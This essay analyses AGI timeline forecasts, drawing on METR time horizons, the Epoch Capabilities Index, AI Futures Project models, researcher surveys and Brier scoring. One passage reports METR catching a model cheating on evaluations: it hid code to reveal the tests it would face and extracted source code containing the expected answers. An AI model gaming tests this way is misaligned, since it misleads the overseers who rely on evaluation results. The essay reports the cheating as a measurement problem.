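Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A forecaster might decide that AGI needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon would then have to grow by a factor of 2,000 ÷ 12, or about 167, which takes about 7.4 doublings (log2(167) ≈ 7.4). Multiplying 7.4 by the doubling time and adding the result to February 2026 gives the date. The table adds an easier target and a stricter one.

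| Target | Doublings | 89 days each | Four months each | 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| A work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| A work-year, if the true starting horizon is a tenth as long | 10.7 | September 2028 | August 2029 | February 2032 |

The 207-day column is close to the seven-month pace from before 2024. The bottom row accounts for Wiblin's objection that METR's human testers were new to each codebase, and that an employee who knew it well might finish in as little as a tenth of the time. A task rated at 12 hours would then take that employee little more than an hour.

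If the target is a task that takes a work-year, the choice of doubling time moves the date by almost two and a half years. Choosing a work-year rather than a work-month as the target moves it by 10 months to two years. Because the trend is exponential, a tenfold error in the starting point shifts the date by only 3.3 doubling times. The method is therefore fairly robust as long as the trend continues, but it doesn't account for a change in the growth rate.

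The trend could speed up or slow down. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a work-year in about November 2027 and becomes infinite in the middle of 2029. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, the horizon reaches a work-year in about July 2029. Both curves look almost straight over the first few doublings, so it is hard to tell them apart from past data.

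The trend could accelerate, because an agent that can already plan and correct itself over a month may need few new skills to manage a year. It could also slow down, because longer projects involve more judgement and slower feedback. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the underlying problem that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size. A degree Celsius is the same step anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that going from one hour to two is the same step as going from 1,000 hours to 2,000.

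### How much of the faster trend comes from RL

The acceleration since 2024 shows up beyond METR's tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines about 40 benchmarks into a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain the problem it addresses: a single benchmark covers a narrow range, so a weak model and a hopeless one both score zero, and strong models all end up near 100%. Their method gives every model an ability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, then chooses the values that best fit

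expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a·(C − D)))

to all the results at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. An old model and a new one might each share a benchmark with some model released between them.

Wiblin reports that ECI scores rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, though other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration. The index and the time horizons have followed similar trends. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam offers the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. A doubling every four months would therefore match a rise of 15 points a year, and a doubling every seven months a rise of about 9.

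Epoch AI finds the acceleration in several measures and links it to the arrival of reasoning models. The link to RL is plausible because the timing roughly fits and the measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Because of this focus, Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

RL's contribution to the acceleration is much harder to estimate. METR's faster trend is fitted to models released since the start of 2024, about nine months before OpenAI released o1. During the same period, developers also improved pretraining, let models reason for longer and built better software for running them as agents. They focused on coding too, because programmers' time is expensive and coding helps with AI research. Each of these changes would lengthen horizons on coding tasks even without better RL, and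 several work only in combination with RL.

A forecaster can still set an upper limit on RL's contribution. A doubling every seven months is 1.7 doublings a year, and a doubling every four months is 3. If RL caused the whole difference between those rates, it supplies 1.3 of the 3 doublings, or about 43% of the present pace. If that contribution now fell by a factor of five, as the slowdown in RL compute growth might imply, the pace would drop to about two doublings a year. The time horizon would then grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a work-year in late 2029 instead of July 2028. That is a delay of about 15 months, even on the assumption most favourable to Ord's argument about RL scaling.

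### Whether a long horizon would be AGI

A 50% success rate is convenient for measurement because METR can estimate the middle of the curve most precisely, but few employers would accept it. In the example with b equal to 1, requiring 80% success divides the horizon by four, so reaching a given horizon takes two more doublings, or eight months at the four-month pace. Requiring 99% divides the horizon by 99 and adds another year and a half to those eight months.

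Those figures depend on the curve holding far from its middle. Wiblin cites a rule of thumb from METR that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help with the tasks it sometimes completes, provided someone can recognise a success. They don't help with the tasks it always fails, so a company would still need some people for that kind of work, however many attempts it paid for.

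The suite also has too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, METR could say little more than that these models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours. Suppose a model solves half of 30 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. The usual 95% margin of error is 18 percentage points either way, so with b equal to 1, the horizon could be anywhere from about 8 to 34 hours.

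Cheating adds further uncertainty. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such runs as failures gives a horizon of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a work-year in December 2028 starting from the lower figure, or by June 2027 starting from the higher one.

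The lower figure is the better guide to useful ability, since an employer gains nothing from a program that only appears to pass. It may be somewhat too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. RLVR rewards any output that passes the checker, so the training that lengthens horizons can also teach models to exploit the tests used to measure them.

### Horizons at work

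All of METR's original tasks have answers that a program can score, and the earlier evidence on shops and month-long projects suggests that models will do worse on other tasks. Naam has tried to measure the gap with data from inside AI companies. He finds that models handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google with 80% success. Estimates based on ECI scores and METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

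If a forecaster starts from 16 minutes in October 2026, a work-year is 12.9 doublings away. The forecast date is then early 2031 if each doubling takes four months and spring 2034 if each takes seven.

However, an 80% horizon for everyday work is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length, such as those caused by unclear instructions or a broken tool. If one request in six fails this way, even the shortest tasks succeed only 83% of the time, and a model whose 80% horizon would otherwise be four hours has a horizon of about 40 minutes. Naam raised OpenAI's own figure to allow for such failures, but the result is still sensitive to how common they are. The horizon's slow growth is stronger evidence than its low level, because a constant rate of these failures would shorten the horizon without stopping it from growing. But the data cover only four months at one company, and employees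 may hand over harder work as models improve.

METR has been adding tests that are closer to research. In September it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR (2026) wrote the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time-horizon plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse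 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results make a single horizon for "AI" hard to defend. A forecaster would do better to track checkable work and work that needs judgement separately, and to use the slower trend to estimate when AGI will arrive. Only the trend for checkable work has enough data points to extrapolate.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, builds the horizon trend into a larger model. For a long time, its main milestone was the automated coder, a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model sets the time horizon required for this milestone and converts that horizon into "effective compute", which is computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Unlike a straight extrapolation, the model includes feedback.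 As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the research, so algorithms improve faster, which makes effective compute grow faster still.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and, because Opus 4.6 impressed him, cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace, so a sizeable part of the change came from a judgement about what the milestone requires.

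By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They came to prefer a measure called coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They extrapolate the uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. A rise in uplift from 1.5 to 3 therefore counts as two doublings, from 0.5 to 2. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

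Their forecast changed much more after METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), at least on tasks that are easy to measure. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI and ruled out extra computing power as the cause.

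Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They now mainly forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, meaning a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. In November, all of them expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. That implies an automated coder by then too, since such a researcher could also write the code. They gave chances of 35 to 65% that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, the milestone closest to AGI, would arrive before 2028.

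| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
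| Run the full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because several of these methods rely on the same few data points from one company. Before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the full model put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. Keeping only the runs that predicted it makes sense if the model is sound and something unlikely happened, but those runs are a poor guide if the model is wrong or the speed-up is smaller than METR thinks. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later.

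If total progress were only 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution would be 1.3^0.8, or about 1.23. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. The low end of METR's range is therefore consistent with his forecast, but the high end would be startling.

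Outsiders cannot easily narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, since the public ones also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the faster pace to greater spending and other inputs. Cotra herself called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

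The forecasters' own scorecard is also hard to reconcile with the new dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their 2025 scenario, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. Yet the speed-up they infer from METR's estimate is five months ahead of that scenario. This mismatch could arise because AI started to help researchers at a lower level of ability than the scenario assumed, or because METR's estimate is too high.

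A forecaster who adds AI-driven acceleration to a horizon trend may count it twice. At four months per doubling, the trend reaches a work-year 29.5 months after February 2026. Dividing by a speed-up of 1.7 shortens that to about 17 months, or July 2027. But if AI was already helping to produce the four-month pace, part of that speed-up is already in the trend, and only further increases in it should bring the date forward.

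The size of those increases depends on whether better AI researchers can do without more computers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, the labour raises total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. He thinks METR's findings strengthen the case for the first stage most. They are also evidence against economists' prediction that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent even a twofold speed-up, though Davidson thinks such a shortage could still slow progress later. He attributes some of the recent pace to RL having made progress easier, rather than to greater research effort. If he is right, part of the acceleration that looks like AI improving itself is a one-off gain from scaling RL.

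## Weighing researchers' forecasts against their record

Anyone who extends a trend has to choose a target and a rate of growth, so forecasters often consult people who have spent years in the field. Those researchers' dates deserve weight only if the researchers have shown some skill at prediction. Most forecasts by RL researchers are too recent to check, but Shane Legg and Alex Irpan made theirs early enough, and in enough detail, to compare with what has happened since.

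### Legg's forecast of 2009

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, written the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg (2009) put the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI at 2025 and the mean at 2028. He gave a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. At the end of 2011 he kept the same forecast, described it as log-normal, and made it conditional on no nuclear war or similar event happening first.

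In a log-normal forecast, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, which produces a long tail of late dates. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that logarithm, then

mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Counting from the start of 2010, the mode is 15 years away and the mean 18, which gives a σ of about 0.35 and a median of about 17 years. The shortest range that holds 90% of the probability is 2018 to 2037, almost the same as the range Legg stated. He therefore gave roughly even odds that AGI would exist by the end of 2026. If it doesn't exist by then, the median of his remaining distribution is in 2031.

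His forecast was less settled at the late end. In an interview at about the same time, he gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as his 10%, 50% and 90% dates, but the log-normal curve reaches 90% in about 2036.

Legg expected computing power to stop being the main obstacle. He predicted that the fastest supercomputer would perform 10^18 operations a second by 2020, and the fastest that year reached a little under half of that. He thought the main question was whether researchers would find the right algorithms, and he was most confident about RL. Neuroscientists had found a system in the brain that resembles temporal-difference learning, and the experts he asked expected to understand it within ten years. He saw the cortex as the hard part and doubted that neuroscience would explain it soon, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce generative models good enough to take the cortex's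 place.

This is close to the combination of pretraining and RL behind today's reasoning models. GPT-2 appeared in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, about when Legg expected good generative models. He was wrong about the methods, since companies did not build these models with the deep belief networks or liquid computation he had listed. He also did not discuss continual learning, so his success in predicting the ingredients is little evidence of how long that last part will take.

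In 2011 Legg added a forecast that people could check sooner. He expected to see, within eight years, an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all of it learned, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 separate systems had learned each of these abilities in rudimentary form, but nobody had combined them. DeepMind's Gato, a single network, came closer in 2022. It could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it did not process sound. The forecast was therefore wrong, by two or three years if we generously count Gato as the system Legg described. Some of his defenders say that someone could have built such a system by 2019 if they had tried, but he had predicted that we would see one, not just that someone could build one.

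In 2025, according to The Decoder, Legg gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI", the lowest of his three levels, by 2028. His median in 2009 was also 2028, but on his original curve it should have moved to late 2030 once 2025 ended without AGI. So either Legg had become more optimistic or he was now forecasting something easier. The second explanation is plausible, because "roughly human level" could mean anything from minimal to full AGI, and he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal.

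### Irpan's moving early dates

Alex Irpan worked on robot learning at Google when he made his forecasts. He defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people in 95% or more of economically valuable work, including physical work.

| Chance of AGI | Forecast in 2015 | Forecast in 2020 | Forecast in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 25% | not given | not given | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
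| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |

He says his main mistake in 2020 was underrating next-token prediction. He had thought that giving GPT-3 anything like intent would be much harder than it sounds. OpenAI then found that training on examples of instructions and good responses was enough to make a model follow instructions. A small model trained this way outperformed an untuned one more than 100 times its size.

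Irpan had also written the most convincing story he could for early AGI. In it, a useful app earned enough to pay for larger models, which attracted more customers and more investment. He called the story unlikely because so many things had to go right, but by 2024 they had gone right. He also raised his estimate of how much progress comes from compute rather than new ideas, from 50% in 2015 to 65% in 2020 and about 80% in 2024.

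Irpan kept his median at 2045 because he was weighing two hypotheses. If scaling is enough, AGI should not take very long, and if it isn't, finding new ideas will take a while. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2028, 70% by 2035 and 100% by 2045 if scaling is enough, and chances of 0%, 2.5% and 25% if it isn't. Giving the scaling hypothesis a weight of one third reproduces Irpan's forecasts of 10%, 25% and 50%. But he wrote that the evidence made scaling "more likely to be true". A weight of 60% would give 18%, 43% and 70%, with a median in about 2038. On these assumptions, his argument justified an earlier median.

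Converting such dates into a chance per year is also useful. Irpan's 2020 forecast implied about a 0.7% chance each year until 2035 and almost 6% after that, a jump one reader objected to at the time. In the 2024 version, the yearly chance rises more smoothly, from about 2% before 2028 to 4% after 2035.

Irpan was half right about RL. He had long thought deep RL from scratch was wildly inefficient, and expected RL to be useful when applied to a model already trained by other means. But in 2024 he found it hard to justify searching for better RL algorithms when the same compute could go into more pretraining. Later that year, OpenAI released o1, which was trained with RL to reason. His 2024 forecast, apparently his latest, therefore doesn't account for most of what RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has since achieved.

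### How far each field had come

Experts may know more about their own field's past than about the future of AI. The economist Robin Hanson built a forecast on this idea in *AI Progress Estimate*. In 2012 he asked people who had worked in a branch of AI for about 20 years how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. He told them to judge the field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, so they wouldn't count only the areas that had since flourished. His own answer for probabilistic AI was 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration.

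If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the time remaining is

20 ÷ f − 20 years

At a constant rate, 10% progress in 20 years leaves 180 years to go, and 5% leaves 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates. He kept adding replies until 2017, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists them. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said that his field, constraint satisfaction, had passed human level 20 years earlier. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates from the replies and reports a median of 372 years from 2020.

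Most of those centuries come from assuming a constant pace. At that pace, a field that covered 5% of the distance in 20 years would need another 380. But if the pace doubles every d years, progress after T years is proportional to 2^(T/d) − 1. If the field's pace had been doubling every ten years all along, and continued to, it would need only 39 more years. With a doubling every five years, it would need 21. More of Hanson's respondents saw a steady or slowing pace than saw acceleration, which is some evidence against such doubling, but few people working in a field can detect a slow doubling.

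When AI Impacts asked the same question in a larger survey in 2016, the answers implied a much shorter wait. The median was 36 years from 2020. Answers from people with less than ten years in their field implied 24 years, and those from the eight people with at least 20 years implied 142. Newcomers may exaggerate the progress they have seen, but we would also expect this pattern if most of the progress was recent.

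Hanson's method also treats fields as if each advanced independently. Cardie's answer implies that language processing would reach human level in 2093, but large language models brought sudden progress in translation, question answering and summarising at the same time. The method has done better in robotics, where progress has been slower.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked researchers for forecast dates in four surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which went to the 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 replied. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. It invited researchers who had published in six conferences and journals, and about 10%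 replied.

| Survey | Answers analysed | 50% date: machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% date: every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Over eight years, the date in the third column moved 19 years earlier. This contradicts what Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, calls Platt's law, the joke that AI is always about 30 years away. But even the latest answers predate DeepSeek's R1 and nearly all large-scale RLVR.

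The gap between the last two columns suggests that people may not hold these views firmly. The wording of the question also had a smaller effect. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. The first wording made the expected wait about 29% shorter, although the two are logically equivalent. Respondents who had studied in North America expected a wait almost three times as long as those who had studied in Asia. Neither seniority nor citations made a clear difference.

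Survey forecasts also depend on how the surveyors analyse the answers. They have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). In 2016, averaging the curves put the 50% date 45 years away, while the median answer to the direct question was 40 years.

### Atari and go on a human amount of practice

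The 2016 survey also collected forecasts for 32 narrower milestones, several of them in games, a traditional area of RL research. These forecasts are a fairer test than the AGI forecasts because some of the predicted dates have now passed.

| Milestone | Median wait | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 3 years | 2019 | Not achieved by 2023 |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft II | 6 years | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professionals in 2018, but Alexander's judges still counted it unmet in 2023 |
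| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 6.6 years | Start of 2023 | Not achieved by 2023 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 years | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 did so on the standard 57 games in 2020 |
| Play a random computer game like a novice within 10 minutes | 12.4 years | Late 2028 | GPT-6 Astra comes close on ARC-AGI-3's small games |
| Beat the best go players after only as many games as they have played | 17.6 years | 2034 | Not yet due |

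Agent57 arrived five years early because its designers could give it far more play than any person gets. Researchers made slower progress on milestones that limited practice. In 2021, EfficientZero achieved a median score slightly above the professional tester's, but it needed 1.9 hours of play per game, almost six times the 20 minutes allowed. That milestone only requires beating a novice, so it may be closer than the ratio suggests. The go milestone is stricter still. The survey guessed that AlphaGo had played 100 million games against itself, 2,000 times the 50,000 it guessed Lee Sedol had played in his life.

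Wording also affects the verdicts. Alexander counts the Atari milestone as unmet in 2023, but he describes it as beating the best human players, whereas the survey asked about professional testers. He also gives mid-2024 as the 2016 panel's date for go, almost ten years before the date Grace and colleagues report, probably because he summarised the same answers differently.

By Alexander's count, the 2016 panel predicted six milestones too early and six too late. By his dates, five milestones were more than a year overdue in 2023, and four of those involved games or folding laundry. The 2022 panel did worse. It predicted nine milestones too late, and at least three of them had been reached before the survey took place. ChatGPT achieved five milestones three months after the survey, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

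His finding that none came late in the second round is uninformative, because the panel's earliest date was 2024 and he graded the round in 2023. The early arrivals are better evidence. Eight came so early that the panel had given them less than a 10% chance of arriving by then, whereas well-calibrated forecasts would produce about three such cases out of 32. But one chatbot accounted for five of the eight, so the errors are not all independent. Researchers have underestimated progress in language and reasoning, and have been too hopeful about physical skills and learning from little practice.

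### The LEAP panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest AGI forecasts from its LEAP panel, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that meets the panel's strict standard for desk work, including a cost limit.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they agree, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on other questions, also gave 80% and put the median at 2047.

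Newspapers can easily misreport the 2050 date, because it assumes that agreement comes this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the year with a 50% chance overall is about 2057, and the chance by 2039 falls from 25% to 20%. The panelists were also predicting what other panelists would say, so someone who expects AGI in 2035, followed by several years of argument about whether it counts, should give a later date. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with such wording before. In *Introducing LEAP*, it changed its description of an earlier result after a reader pointed out that an expected share of panelists is not the probability of an event. Everyone could be sure that 23% of the panel will call progress "rapid" without anyone thinking that rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening.

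The same wave included a forecast that people could check almost at once. METR's best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so the experts had in effect predicted a doubling every seven months, the pace that ended in 2024. A doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours.

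The panel's median date for an eight-hour horizon, 2030, now also looks too late, since Mythos is only 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. This is a reason to move the panel's AGI date earlier, but by much less than its error on the benchmark, because models have advanced fastest on software tasks with checkable answers.

### Current dates

| Who | What is forecast | Stated | Date | Main reason |
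|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35 to 65% before 2028 | AI already speeds up AI research |
| Legg, in The Decoder | Minimal AGI | 2025 | 50% by 2028 | In 2009: growing compute, and learned models combined with RL |
| Demis Hassabis | All human cognitive abilities | 2026 | About 2030 | One or two more breakthroughs may be enough |
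| Richard Sutton | Human-level AI | About 2025 | 25% within five years | Today's technology is enough, given the right algorithms |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | June 2025 | 50% by 2032 | Models do not learn on the job |
| Andrej Karpathy | AGI | October 2025 | About ten years away | Agents lacked continual learning and computer skills |
| 1,580 researchers, in Portfolio | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 | Pooled answers |
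| Irpan | 95% of valuable work | 2024 | 10% by 2028, 50% by 2045 | Scaling may be enough, but new ideas would take long |
| LEAP experts | Top-tenth performance in all desk work, with a limit on cost | April–May 2026 | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Pooled answers |

Legg, Sutton and Irpan all have a background in RL, and they disagree about as much as everyone else. Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Sutton for their work on RL, gave no date when Brodsky interviewed him. He said he saw no use in making human-level intelligence a goal.

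Not all recent statements give early dates either. The first and last rows are both from 2026. Their dates differ partly because their targets differ, and partly because the AI Futures Project relied heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which appeared after the LEAP survey.

A smaller poll shows how much the choice of respondents and definition can change the answer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews questioned 103 AI paper authors in October. AGI meant a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years, yet 52% thought it needed a fundamental discovery. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% thought both that AGI needed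 such a discovery and that it already existed or would within five years. With a sample this small, each percentage could be off by up to ten points.

### Interests and blind spots

Company forecasts attract the most suspicion, since the promise of AGI helps to raise money. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast is due within months, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sets out a sceptic's case against it. But companies know the most about unreleased models, so ignoring their forecasts would discard useful information. An outside check such as METR's is the best way to use what companies know without relying on their word.

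Critics of language models have interests too. Sutton and Silver have each founded a company on the idea that agents should learn from experience, and such a company is easier to fund if investors believe that the usual method will fall short. Attachment to a method can also bias a forecast when no money is involved. In 2009 Legg, who had done his doctorate on the theory of general RL agents, regarded RL as nearly understood and the cortex, which other people studied, as the hard part. Irpan, by contrast, gave less credit to his own speciality as the evidence changed, which is a reason to take him seriously.

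A survey's results depend partly on who is surveyed. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference devoted to building AGI, whose median for AI passing a Turing test was 2040. People who attend such a conference are likely to be optimists. The large surveys probably have the opposite bias. Portfolio notes that leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample, so their researchers are probably under-represented.

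Some people discount early dates because AI has a history of hype. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* cites research that places the peak of that hype between 1956 and 1973 and finds that people exaggerate how much the best-known predictions promised, even in that period. Recent forecasts have erred in both directions, so no simple correction would fix them. Survey panels have underestimated progress on benchmarks, while actual progress has run at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, by Lifland and colleagues' own grading in August. Opinion also shifts with the news. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts how short timelines became popular after o1 and o3, gave way to scepticism during 2025, and returned in early 2026.

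Wording can distort a forecast more than any of these biases. In the 2016 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast date by 77 years. Before discounting a researcher's date for self-interest, a forecaster should check that the researcher was answering the right question.

### Scoring a dated forecast

A forecast needs an exact event, a deadline, a probability and a way to decide the outcome before anyone can score it. "AGI in about ten years" has none of these. The usual measure is the Brier score,

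(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. The score rewards honesty. Someone who believes the chance is 30% and reports p expects a score of 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is lowest when p is 0.3.

| AGI by the end of 2035 | Probability | Score if it arrives | Score if it doesn't |
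|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's curve of 2009 | 89% | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Irpan in 2020 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Irpan in 2024 | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |

The comparison is fair only if the same event counts for both men, and Irpan's definition includes physical work. Scoring a forecast at a single deadline also ignores most of it. A scorer can use the whole forecast by applying the formula at the end of every year, comparing the probability that AGI would have arrived by then with what happened, and adding up the results. If AGI arrives in 2033, someone who was certain of 2030 scores 3, one point for each year of error. Someone who split the probability equally between 2030 and 2036 scores 1.5, a quarter point for each of the six years between those dates.

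Legg's forecast assumed no catastrophe, and the AI Futures Project's assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. If such a condition fails, the forecast should get no score. Forecasters should say in advance what would count as a catastrophe or a deliberate slowdown. Otherwise, a short pause by one company could excuse any miss.

Because AGI can arrive only once, a forecaster's record has to come mostly from smaller questions, such as next year's time horizon, and it has to be compared with a baseline. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. The site beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The AI questions may have been harder, but on this evidence even practised forecasters have less of an edge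 on AI questions.

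## Combining the evidence into one forecast

Averaging all the published dates would count much of the evidence several times, because the AI Futures Project bases its dates partly on METR's work, and Metaculus forecasters can read both before they answer. A safer method is to start with a few hypotheses about how AI develops and use each piece of evidence only once.

### Two hypotheses

The two scenarios that Irpan weighs are a good starting point for a forecast. In the first, scaling is enough to reach AGI and solves most of the remaining problems. In the second, developers reach the limits of scaling without achieving AGI and need ideas very different from today's methods.

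If w is the weight on the first hypothesis, and P1 and P2 are the chances of AGI by year t under each, the combined forecast is

P(AGI by t) = w·P1(t) + (1 − w)·P2(t)

All the numbers below are illustrative, and they are not the ones used earlier to reproduce Irpan's own dates.

| | By 2028 | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough | 15% | 50% | 85% | 95% | 2030 |
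| New ideas are needed | 1% | 5% | 25% | 60% | 2042 |
| Weights 30/70 | 5.2% | 18.5% | 43% | 70.5% | 2037 |
| Weights 50/50 | 8% | 27.5% | 55% | 77.5% | 2034 |
| Weights 70/30 | 10.8% | 36.5% | 67% | 84.5% | 2032 |

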